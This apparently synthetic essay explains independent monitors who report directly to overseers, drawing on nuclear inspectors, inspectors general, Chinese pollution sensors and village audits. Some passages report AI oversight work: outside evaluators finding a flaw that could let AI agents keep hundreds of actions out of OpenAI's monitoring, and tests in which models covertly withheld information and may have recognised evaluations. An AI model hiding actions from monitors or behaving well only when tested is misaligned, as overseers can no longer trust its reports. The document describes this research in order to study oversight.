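# Independent monitors who report directly to overseers: their design, their independence and their capture

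## What an independent monitor is

An independent monitor is a person, organisation or machine that watches another organisation or system and reports on it to whoever has authority over it, by a route that the managers being watched cannot block. Legislatures, courts, regulators and company boards rely on such monitors because they oversee bodies they cannot observe from day to day, and because ordinary reports reach them through managers who have reasons to present things favourably.

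The resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants are an example of independent monitors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors, stations at least two of its own employees at every plant. In 2022 the NRC counted about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They usually live in the towns around the plants. According to a 2013 NRC booklet, an inspector starts the morning in the control room, where the operators describe the reactor's condition. The inspector sits in on the meeting where plant officials go through the day's schedule, and reports the plant's status to an NRC regional office. The inspector spends the rest of the day walking the site, reading logbooks, watching tests and repairs, and talking to workers who have safety concerns. If something urgent turns up, the inspector tells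 plant management immediately. Findings also go to the inspector's superiors at the NRC and into a quarterly public report.

The NRC is the overseer, which has authority over the plant and receives the inspector's reports. The plant and the company that runs it are the monitored system. The inspector is the monitor, a dedicated observer who investigates and reports but does not run any part of the plant.

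The inspector is independent of the plant but not of the NRC. Under the agency's manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025), supervisors should speak to resident inspectors several times a week, must assess each inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review, and must make sure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. Senior NRC officials also ask plant executives for their views on the inspections, and must check any complaint before acting on it. The plant therefore has some influence over how the NRC judges its inspectors, but it cannot remove one.

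An overseer can also weaken its own monitors without any involvement from the monitored system, and a monitor's independence from that system cannot make up for an overseer that does not want to know about problems. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that in March 2026 the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, although officials said the cuts would not affect the resident inspectors. Nilsen also noted that the Fukushima meltdown in Japan followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems.

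Other fields fill the same three roles differently. Inspectors general work inside US federal agencies, look for fraud, waste and abuse, and report to both Congress and the head of the agency. Bank examiners are government supervisors who check the soundness of banks, and some work permanently inside the largest ones. A corporate monitor is an outsider, often a lawyer, whom a company accepts under a settlement or court order to check whether it is keeping its promises to reform. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems, to assess it. AI models can also be monitors, reading through other AI models' actions and flagging suspicious ones for people to examine.

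### Direct channel, independence, access and capture

A direct channel is a route from monitor to overseer that the managers of the monitored system cannot block or edit. It need not be secret. Managers of a nuclear plant often hear of an inspector's finding before the NRC's regional office does, but they cannot stop it from reaching that office.

A monitor is independent when the system it monitors has no power over its appointment, removal or pay, or over the scope, methods and publication of its work. A monitor may be independent in some of these respects and not in others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (2026). But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its rival OpenAI choose which evaluators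 to let in, which experts see as a threat to independence, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026).

Access is what the monitor can see, where it can go and whom it can question. Nuclear inspectors' access does not depend on a manager's goodwill. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* entitles them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and plant staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived.

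A monitor is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the monitored system or to share its outlook. This can happen without a bribe or any intention to mislead. Only partiality counts as capture, but the NRC's manual chapter defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", since an inspector who dislikes a plant will also misreport it.

It is easy to find or imagine monitors that have some of these four properties but not others, though people tend to confuse the properties and assume that a monitor with one has the rest.

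A company safety officer has a direct channel to the board if she has a fixed slot at every meeting and nobody vets what she tells the directors. But she is not independent if the chief executive sets her bonus, can dismiss her, and decides which files she sees.

METR's early work was closer to independence without access. No AI company employed its staff. Yet METR, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described its first tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and called for formal arrangements and access commitments. It quoted an earlier statement about GPT-4, the OpenAI model that its staff had tested while they were still part of the Alignment Research Center. Before anyone could reliably judge that model's risky abilities at launch, the testers would need to examine the final version and to do their own fine-tuning, which means training the model further to bring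 out what it can do. (The independence was not perfect either. Companies had supplied free computing credits for METR's research.)

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave outside evaluators good access to its monitoring system but kept the final say over what they made public. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into the company for three weeks. The two had what they called "a deep level of access" to internal code and documentation, and they found several new flaws in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive passages from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own, as Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's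 AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

An organisation may also pay the monitor to which it gives access. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it promised such evaluators access comparable to an employee's and acknowledged that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

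A monitor can be captured whether it has all of the other three properties or none of them. A quality checker who reports only to the plant manager, sees only what the manager hands over and wants above all to please him is captured and has none of the three. The well-placed monitor is a harder case. In an early report to Congress, the NRC explained that its resident inspectors worked without an escort and fetched documents for themselves. It was responding in part to legislators' worry that inspectors in such frequent contact with plant staff might lose their objectivity. Good access brings that contact, so improving one property can put another at risk.

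### Roles that resemble a monitor's

Several other people gather information inside organisations and report it upwards. One question about each is usually enough to tell whether they are doing a monitor's work.

Unlike a line manager, an independent monitor does not have to answer for the results of the work being monitored. A maintenance chief who tells the board that the pumps are in good order is reporting on his own work. A resident inspector who finds a faulty pump tells the plant's operators, who fix it. If the inspector began to direct repairs, the next report would be partly about the inspector's own decisions.

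A monitor's job is to find problems, whereas a whistleblower comes across them while doing something else. A welder who notices cracked pipework and tells the resident inspector is a whistleblower. The inspector would have had to look at the pipework even if nobody had complained. Monitors rely heavily on whistleblowers, so it matters a great deal whether employees can reach them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside it as "embedded assessors". One of the organisations, Apollo Research, disclosed that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. In an interview for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale,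 objected that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, but a worker with something damaging to report may still not want the company to know about the conversation.

An organisational ombuds, the type of ombudsman now common inside companies and universities, differs from a monitor in that the person who brings a problem decides whether the overseer hears about it. Like a monitor, the ombuds reports to the highest level of leadership and stands outside the ordinary chain of command. *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds* (Rowe and MacAllister, 2025) explains that the ombuds shares what a visitor has said only with the visitor's permission, and even then at the ombuds's own discretion, with rare exceptions such as an imminent risk of serious harm. The ombuds does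 no formal investigations and keeps no identifiable case records. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community* (2026) would keep these rules, and would still have the ombuds bring wider problems to the organisation's attention while protecting identities.

Those limits make sense for the purpose. Frightened employees will talk to someone who keeps confidences, and the organisation learns of troubles that it would otherwise miss. But an overseer who relied on an ombuds as a monitor would hear only what visitors allowed the ombuds to pass on. The word's older meaning is much closer to monitoring. A classical ombudsman takes complaints from citizens, has some formal functions and often decides who was right.

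An outside auditor typically starts from a statement that the organisation has written about itself, tests it and leaves. A monitor is there before any such statement exists and writes its own account. The difference is one of degree. METR (2025) worked much like an auditor when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. All of METR's nonpublic evidence came from the company, in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR has since moved closer to the role of a monitor. Infobae reported in *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk evaluators, and compared them to the resident examiners in large banks.

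The last role to distinguish from a monitor's is that of the regulator, which can order changes. Resident inspectors are easy to confuse with regulators because they work for one, but an inspector does not decide alone how serious a finding is or whether to penalise the plant. NRC managers oversee those decisions. In the nuclear case, the regulator is the overseer and the inspector is its monitor. A monitor can also exist without a regulator. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but METR cannot make the company act on them. Its reports can have influence only through their readers, few of whom have any authority over Anthropic.

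### Captured monitors and captured findings

A captured finding is a report that the monitored system has distorted even though the monitor is honest. For example, an inspector might ask a plant for a year of test records on an emergency pump. The maintenance staff hand over the records of the ten tests the pump passed but leave out two failures, which are in a folder the inspector doesn't know about. The inspector reads the ten records carefully and wrongly reports that the pump is reliable.

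Now suppose that the inspector sees all twelve records but leaves out the two failures, having known the maintenance crew for years and trusting them to fix the problems. The NRC receives a report identical to the earlier one and cannot tell from it whether the inspector never saw the failures or chose to omit them. Replacing the second inspector would probably help, but replacing the first would not, because a newcomer who received the same ten records would write the same report. The first case calls for a monitor who can search the plant's files or watch the next test in person. NRC supervisors therefore have to assess both whether an inspector independently verifies what the plant provides and whether the inspector interprets the facts without bias.

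When the monitored system is an AI model, a finding can be wrong even if nobody hides a record. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI described tests it built with Apollo Research for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The testers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. After special training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that models may be getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated, which could confound the results. If the models behaved well partly because they had spotted a test, the low rates overstate how well they behave elsewhere, even though the testers reported them in good faith. Anthropic, in *An update on independent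 evaluators* (2026), treats the skill of noticing such failures as part of the expertise an evaluator needs, separate from independence.

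## The direct channel and what it bypasses

An honest and accurate finding is of little use if it does not reach the overseer intact. In a large organisation, news of a cracked pipe usually passes from a shift supervisor to a section head, a plant manager, a divisional director and the chief executive before it reaches the board. Each of them shortens the account, merges it with others and decides how much the next person needs to know. Important details can be lost even when everyone acts in good faith, since a director who passed on everything she heard would overwhelm the chief executive.

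### The control-loss formula

The standard formula for this loss comes from an economist's attempt to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, supposed that managers at each level transmit only a fraction *a* of what they receive. After *n* levels, the share that is left is

*a*ⁿ

If *a* is 0.9 and there are five levels, the share is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. About two-fifths of the content is lost, although each manager loses only a tenth of what they receive. The arithmetic is the same for orders going down and reports going up.

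The loss depends heavily on the number of levels. At the same rate of 90% per level, 73% of the content gets through three levels and 31% gets through eleven. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, which applies Williamson's model to compare remedies such as a second hierarchy alongside the first, simulates organizations with three to eleven levels. For 90% of the content to survive five levels, each manager would have to pass on about 98%. A direct channel that removes four of those levels gets the same result with the original 90% rate.

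Williamson held *a* constant over time. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) simulated hierarchies in which the quality of communication between levels changes, and argued that every hierarchy eventually loses control and cannot regain it. This conclusion is a conjecture based on the simulation, and it does not depend on anyone lying.

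Williamson's formula leaves out deliberate filtering. Its *a* is the same for every piece of news, whereas managers who filter hold back the reports that make them look bad. Suppose a hundred good reports and ten bad ones must pass through five levels of managers. If each level loses a tenth of the reports at random, about 59 good reports and six bad ones reach the overseer, who can still see that roughly one report in eleven is bad. If each level instead passes on every good report but only half of the bad ones, all hundred good reports arrive and probably none of the bad ones.

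Sending a report twice guards against carelessness, but not against a manager who wants to suppress it. If each copy has an independent 59% chance of getting through, sending two raises the chance that at least one arrives to 83%. But a manager who suppresses the first copy can suppress the second too, so the organisation needs a route that avoids him.

### Chinese air monitors

China's government tried a direct channel for air pollution data. Before that, city officials' promotions depended partly on meeting environmental targets, and their own cities' environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings and sent them to the central authorities, who did not check them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number.

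From 2013 the central government connected the monitoring stations to a national system. Readings went to the centre in real time and appeared every hour on public websites, and software raised an alert when readings from nearby stations did not match. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) collected the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 stations, and compared readings of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, just before and just after it. Connecting a station to the system does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump would mean that the earlier figures had been too low.

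Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch, so the cities had been reporting roughly two-thirds of the pollution that the new system recorded. The higher readings persisted through the following year.

Greenstone and colleagues ruled out several innocent explanations for the jump. The government had kept the same instruments and method for measuring PM10. Satellite measurements of haze, which city officials could not alter, showed no jump on the same dates. Cities could switch before their deadline, so a mayor might have picked a season when falling pollution would mask the change, but in the 84 cities that switched exactly on the deadline the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. The new system also required readings from 20 hours of the day instead of 12, but this alone did not produce the jump.

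The pattern across pollutants and cities fits deliberate understatement. PM10 determined a city's score on the national air pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from changing the other figures. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change. The data allowed separate estimates for 74 cities. More than 70% of these were positive, 33 of them statistically significantly so, and twelve exceeded 75 micrograms. Understatement was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, whose leaders had more to hide. A measure of corruption convictions among local civil servants did not predict it.

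The reform simultaneously let the centre receive data without the bureaus' help, gave it remote control over data quality, and let the public see each reading within the hour. The jump reflects all of these changes together, so nobody can say how much of it direct reporting to the ministry would have produced without the automatic checks.

City officials then turned to the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) cites the environment ministry's reports of officials spraying water near monitoring stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings fell suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose. In 2016 the ministry transferred control of the stations from the cities to private firms it chose. Many cities responded by awarding those firms other contracts, after which reported pollution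 fell but the satellite readings did not. A direct channel protects readings only once they enter it, so it cannot stop officials from tampering with the air around the sensor.

### Audits and comment forms in Indonesia

An experiment on Indonesian village roads tested two ways to bypass local officials, one through government auditors and one through the villagers. A national programme, financed by a World Bank loan, gave villages typically about $8,800 each to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. Before drawing each further instalment, the team had to explain its spending to an open village meeting, but usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the local elite.

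In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 of these villages. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villagers learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit stayed at its usual 4%. The auditors would report their findings to the central government and read them out at a village meeting, so the village team could not hide the findings from either audience.

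Such an experiment has to measure theft without trusting the thieves or the auditors. After the roads were finished, Olken sent engineers to dig ten sample holes in each one and calculate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. He counted the gap between the resulting cost estimate and the village's accounts as missing money. Some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off trucks, so he also built four 60-metre test roads under supervision to measure the normal loss.

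In villages facing the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Olken estimates a reduction of about eight percentage points across his statistical methods, although one method gave only 4.8 points for the road alone, which chance could explain. The audits cost about $335 per village, and theft fell by about $468.

The reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an early audit did no better than villages still waiting for one. The auditors' scores did not support Olken's reasonable worry that auditors would take bribes and that more auditing would merely move stolen money from village officials to auditors. Villages with better marks for their paperwork also had less money missing by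 the engineers' separate measure.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly a missing receipt or an informal tender, which would not convict anyone. Village officials may have found other ways to profit, since the auditors did not check who got jobs on the road. About 30% of all households had someone working there, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. Olken thinks officials were probably replacing theft with nepotism, but he could not rule out that relatives were more reliable workers.

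To test monitoring by villagers, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations to the accountability meetings handed out in each selected village. In some villages he attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. Villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting to a sealed box, and one of his staff summarised them aloud at the meeting. On average, the forms did not measurably reduce the missing money.

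The average combines two ways of distributing the forms. In half of these villages, chosen at random, schoolchildren took the forms home. In the other half, neighbourhood heads, who belonged to the village government, handed them out. Where the forms went through schools, missing money fell by five to nine percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, though only some of those estimates were statistically significant. Where they went through the neighbourhood heads, there was no reduction. The forms that the heads distributed also came back with more favourable comments, although more money was missing in those villages. Olken concluded that the heads had steered the forms to people who already liked the project.

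The sealed box was secure in both halves of the experiment, but the neighbourhood heads interfered earlier by deciding who would have a form to put in it. An overseer who wants to know whether a channel is direct therefore has to check who can submit reports as well as how the reports travel. OpenAI's pre-approved list of contacts for Apollo Research's assessors also gives the company some control over access to a channel.

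### Who can block the channel

Most organisations cannot replace their managers' reports with an automatic data feed, so they rely on a person who has the right to bypass the managers and report directly to overseers. These rights differ mainly in who can still interfere.

Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's accounts and controls. If they report to the finance director, the person whose figures they check can delay the audit. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, found that the company had been recording ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Her department reported to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who asked her to delay the audit. She went instead to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee, a group of directors responsible for the company's accounts. WorldCom soon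 announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of costs.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later. Under section 301, the audit committee of a listed company must consist of independent directors, and the outside auditors must report directly to it. The committee must also have a procedure for receiving employees' confidential, anonymous concerns about accounting. The Act does not specify whom internal auditors report to, but the Institute of Internal Auditors, which writes the profession's standards, expects the head of internal audit to report directly to the board and to meet it without senior management in the room. In practice the chief executive often still handles administrative matters, such as approving expenses, and the company being audited pays the auditors' salaries. An executive can therefore make an auditor's life uncomfortable but cannot keep a report from the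 committee. The committee can still ignore the report, and the arrangement gives the auditor no further route outside the company.

The chance that somebody will use such a route can affect behaviour even when nobody does. Friebel and Guriev (2004), in *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms*, modelled a company whose top managers inflate its earnings and whose division managers could expose them. The top managers have to pay the division managers to keep quiet. A division manager can prove the fraud more easily when the division's own results are poor, so poor results improve his bargaining position, which gives him less reason to work for good ones.

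The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 gives the officer the right to report directly to "the highest management level" and forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. A marketing director who wants to reuse customers' data cannot stop the officer from telling the chief executive that the plan is illegal.

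The chief executive may want the plan too. In that case the person at the end of the channel is also one of the people the officer is watching, and an internal report will achieve little. Article 39 partly makes up for this by having the officer cooperate with the national data protection authority and act as its contact point. The officer thus has a line to an outside regulator that no manager can lawfully close, although the regulation does not oblige the officer to report every breach of the rules along it. (US inspectors general have both ends written into one procedure: they send their regular reports to Congress through the head of the agency, who may attach comments.)

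The Qing emperors of China removed the intermediaries altogether. Routine memorials, the ordinary reports to the throne, passed through offices in the capital where clerks opened, checked and copied them before the emperor saw them, so officials along the way could warn the people concerned. In the late seventeenth century the Kangxi emperor began to let a few trusted men write to him privately. Cao Yin, who ran the imperial textile factory in Nanjing, sent him news of the harvest, the price of rice and the conduct of local officials. These secret palace memorials travelled in locked boxes. The emperor read them himself, wrote comments on them in red ink and returned them to their authors.

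His successor, the Yongzheng emperor, extended the privilege to many more officials. Several men in the same province could now write to him without knowing what the others had written, so he could compare their accounts, and a governor who hid a bad harvest risked exposure by a subordinate. The officials being watched could not block these reports. But each additional correspondent gave the emperor more to read, and his time was limited. In the eighteenth century the emperors came to rely on a small group of close advisers, the Grand Council, to process the memorials and draft replies. Memorials that had once gone straight to the emperor now passed through a staff that had to decide what deserved his attention.

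### The case against bypassing managers

Most firms discourage employees from going over their manager's head. Fear of losing control may explain some of this, but economists have offered two reasons a sensible owner might choose the same rule.

Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, an article that the *RAND Journal of Economics* published in 2004, argue that a strict chain of command makes managers willing to hire able people. Their argument runs as follows:

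1. Managers choose and train their own subordinates, and top management cannot fully check how well they do it.
2. A good subordinate could do the manager's job, and the job pays more than hers.
3. If she is better than her manager, she can prove it, provided that she can reach top management. Her evidence is hard information, which she can hide but cannot forge. She might, for example, produce a memo showing that she recommended a better investment than the one he made.
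4. Top management, on seeing the proof, will give her the job and dismiss him.
5. A weak manager therefore has a reason to hire people who are no better than he is.

When subordinates can report directly to the top, a manager may still prefer weak staff even though poor results could lose him his job. Friebel and Raith include this risk in their model, and a small example shows why it may not be enough to make him hire well. Suppose that a weak manager's unit succeeds 40% of the time with an able subordinate and 20% of the time with a weak one, and that he keeps his job only if the unit succeeds and nobody has proved him inferior. If subordinates cannot reach the top, hiring an able one doubles his chance of survival from 20% to 40%. If an able subordinate has an even chance of getting proof of his inferiority to the top, his chance of survival with her falls to half of 40%, or 20%, so he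 gains nothing by hiring her. If the channel is more open still, he is safer with the weak one.

The unit then performs worse, and top management learns nothing through the open channel, because a weak subordinate has no high ability to demonstrate. In the model, a fully closed channel beats a fully open one when top management has no control over hiring, future profits matter no more than present ones, and openness has no other benefits.

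Those conditions are narrow, and Friebel and Raith argue that top management should open the channel further if it can supervise hiring more closely, if the pay gap between manager and subordinate is small, or if open communication brings other benefits. Often a partly open channel is best. They also list ways to protect hiring while keeping the channel open. A company could promote people only into other departments, promote by seniority, or promise severance pay to a manager who delivered good results and still lost his job to a subordinate. Each has drawbacks, such as promotion by seniority rewarding people for waiting.

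Their evidence that real managers behave like this is indirect. They quote management writers who warn that going over a manager's head causes resentment, and a survey in which only 9% of 305 firms let subordinates appraise their bosses. Neither shows that managers in more open firms hire weaker people.

The argument also has little force against a dedicated monitor. Resident nuclear inspectors and government auditors in Indonesian villages are not candidates for the jobs of the people they monitor, so a plant manager would not protect his position from an inspector by hiring bad engineers. The problem returns if the overseer uses the monitor to find out which employees are better than their bosses. Able engineers could then make their case through the inspector, and a manager would have the same reason to avoid hiring them.

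Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, make a different argument, in which the harm comes from an overseer who knows too much. They imagine a subordinate who has to work to discover which of many possible projects are any good. The overseer can also investigate, and she has the final say. If she learns enough to judge for herself, she picks the project she likes best, which may not be his. If she remains ignorant, she approves whatever he proposes, since he at least knows something. His effort is worth making only when she is ignorant. The amount he puts in satisfies

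(1 − *E*) × *b* = *g*′(*e*)

where *E* is the chance that the overseer is well informed, *b* is what his favourite project is worth to him, *e* is his chance of finding it, and *g*′(*e*) is the cost to him of raising that chance a little. As *E* rises, the left side shrinks and he makes less effort. If the cost of each further step rises in proportion to the effort he is already making, an overseer who goes from being informed 20% of the time to 60% cuts his effort in half, because the chance that she leaves the choice to him falls from 80% to 40%.

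This does not necessarily hurt the overseer. She gets more of the projects she wants but fewer ideas to choose from, and either effect can be larger. Aghion and Tirole argue that an overseer may sometimes do better to stay busy with other things, because her subordinates then know that she will not interfere.

They also explain why a subordinate might stop volunteering information. He benefits from telling his superior something only if he would be happy with the choice she then makes. When their interests are far apart, he does better to keep it to himself and hope that she approves his proposal without examining it. So if an overseer uses a monitor's reports to overrule managers on ordinary decisions, the managers may put less information in their own reports.

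Aghion and Tirole exclude the most common kind of monitoring from their argument about initiative. When both sides know in advance which acts are wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, more checking makes people behave better. Village officials knew that charging for sand they had not bought was theft, so audits had no useful initiative to discourage, and the officials stole less when they expected an auditor.

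An overseer can also know a great deal and rarely act on it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that she can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. She can also let subordinates start projects without her approval but keep the power to stop them. Stopping a project has drawbacks, so she does it only when the damage is serious. The NRC treats nuclear plants somewhat like this. It hears about nearly everything from its resident inspectors but steps in when safety is at stake.

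Both arguments apply fully to, for example, a private line that lets a research laboratory's engineers tell the board that their director is backing the wrong design. An engineer might get the director's job by using the line, and choosing a design is a matter of judgement in which the board wants the director to show initiative. If the board accepts only reports of falsified test results, an honest director has no reason to fear hiring the best engineers available, and the director still chooses the design.

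## Appointment, removal and budget

A manager who cannot block a monitor's reports may still be able to choose the monitor, dismiss her, cut her budget or order her to drop an inquiry. The manager chooses the monitor before there is anything to report. The power to dismiss her works mostly as a threat, because she knows about it while she decides what to write. A budget cut works more slowly and is easier to justify on other grounds. An order to drop an inquiry can target a single investigation, but it is hard to disguise.

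The NRC holds all four powers over its resident inspectors, which works well as long as the NRC wants to know what is wrong at a plant. When an overseer has something to hide, the monitor needs to be independent of the overseer as well as of the organization being monitored.

The US President oversees every federal department, but when the misconduct is his own, he is also one of the people the department's inspector general is monitoring.

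### The Inspector General Act

After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed the Inspector General Act of 1978, which placed inspectors general in twelve departments and agencies. Many more have them now. Their offices are established by statute (Wilhelm 2023, *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*), so a cabinet secretary cannot abolish one by administrative order.

The President nominates the inspector general of a large department and the Senate confirms the choice. The Act requires both to ignore party affiliation and to look for integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigation. The inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the department's head or deputy head and reports to nobody below them. Neither may normally stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. A few department heads, including the defence secretary and the attorney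 general, may do so for reasons such as national security, but Congress must then be notified.

| Power over a large department's inspector general | Department head | President | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | None | Nominates | Senate confirms or rejects |
| Dismissal | None | May dismiss, with notice and reasons | Receives the notice but cannot stop the dismissal |
| Budget | Forwards a request | Proposes a figure | Decides the amount |
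| Stopping an inquiry | Only in a few departments, for listed reasons | No express power, but can dismiss | No express power, but can withhold money |

The monitored department has very little control over its inspector general's appointment, removal or budget. At about thirty smaller agencies, however, the agency's own head or board appoints the inspector general and can remove them.

Inspectors general report to Congress through the agency head every six months, and the head has 30 days to forward each report. An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" problems reports them to the head immediately, and the head must forward the report to Congress within seven days. This procedure is known as the seven-day letter. The head may not edit or withhold either kind of report.

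Inspectors general rarely send seven-day letters. The acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency sent one in October 2019 because the agency's chief of staff would not cooperate with two of the office's inquiries. The possibility of a letter may matter more than the letters themselves, because an agency head who knows Congress could hear of a dispute within a week has a reason to settle it.

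Both procedures require the agency head to pass on a message without changing it, so they depend on the agency head obeying the law.

### The complaint that did not arrive

In 1998 Congress gave intelligence employees a similar route. An employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or to the Director of National Intelligence, a post created later. The recipient then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

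On 12 August 2019 an anonymous intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used his office to press Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, his likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, judged the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department. He kept the complaint after the department's lawyers concluded that it was not an "urgent concern" in the legal sense, because the President is not a member of the intelligence community and his conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

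Maguire had no right to withhold an urgent concern, but people who worked for the President decided whether a complaint counted as one. More than sixty inspectors general later asked the Justice Department to withdraw or change its opinion on that question.

On 9 September Atkinson told the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee that the complaint existed and that they had not received it, but he did not send it to Congress on his own authority. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena four days later, and journalists soon worked out what the complaint was about. On 24 September the Speaker of the House announced an impeachment inquiry and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. The White House handed it over the next day, about three weeks late.

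The complaint reached Congress because Congress knew that someone was blocking it. If Atkinson had been unable to reveal that it existed, the committee would have had nothing to subpoena. An overseer can easily build in this protection, for instance by having the monitor number its reports in sequence, so that a missing report leaves a gap.

In April 2020, two months after the Senate acquitted Trump, he told Congress that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Atkinson and was dismissing him. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put Atkinson on leave for the whole period.

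### Notice and reasons

Congress has never limited the grounds on which a president may dismiss a department's inspector general, but it has tried to make dismissal embarrassing. The 1978 Act required the President only to tell Congress his reasons. Justice Department lawyers had argued in 1977 that such a requirement improperly restricted the President's power to remove his own officials. When Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, he dismissed all the inspectors general he had inherited, then reappointed several after members of Congress objected.

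An amendment in 2008 added the 30 days' notice, to give Congress time to ask questions before an inspector general left, but did not specify how good the reasons had to be. In 2009 Barack Obama dismissed Gerald Walpin, inspector general of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme, saying he no longer had the fullest confidence in him. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that this explanation satisfied the law. Trump used almost the same words in 2020 to dismiss Atkinson and Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general. He temporarily replaced Linick with Stephen Akard, who already ran an office in the department he would now be monitoring.

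Congress responded to the 2020 dismissals by tightening the rule (The Washington Times, 2025). Since 2022 the President must give Congress the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a dismissal, and must generally choose temporary replacements from the staff of the inspectors general. He may still dismiss an inspector general for any reason, as long as he states it in writing.

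### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government without notifying Congress. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* puts the number at 17. Lawfare reports dismissals at 18 agencies and describes a report by Senator Gary Peters that lists 19 inspectors general. Among the cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept theirs. Department heads cannot dismiss an inspector general, but they do control access to their buildings. After the dismissals, the agencies cut off the officials' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

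Eight of them sued in February 2025, arguing that Trump had given Congress neither the notice nor the reasons that the law required. On 24 September, District Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the Act, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general. Courts order such a remedy only to prevent irreparable harm, and she did not think that losing 30 days in office qualified. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given Congress proper notice and lawfully removed them a month later.

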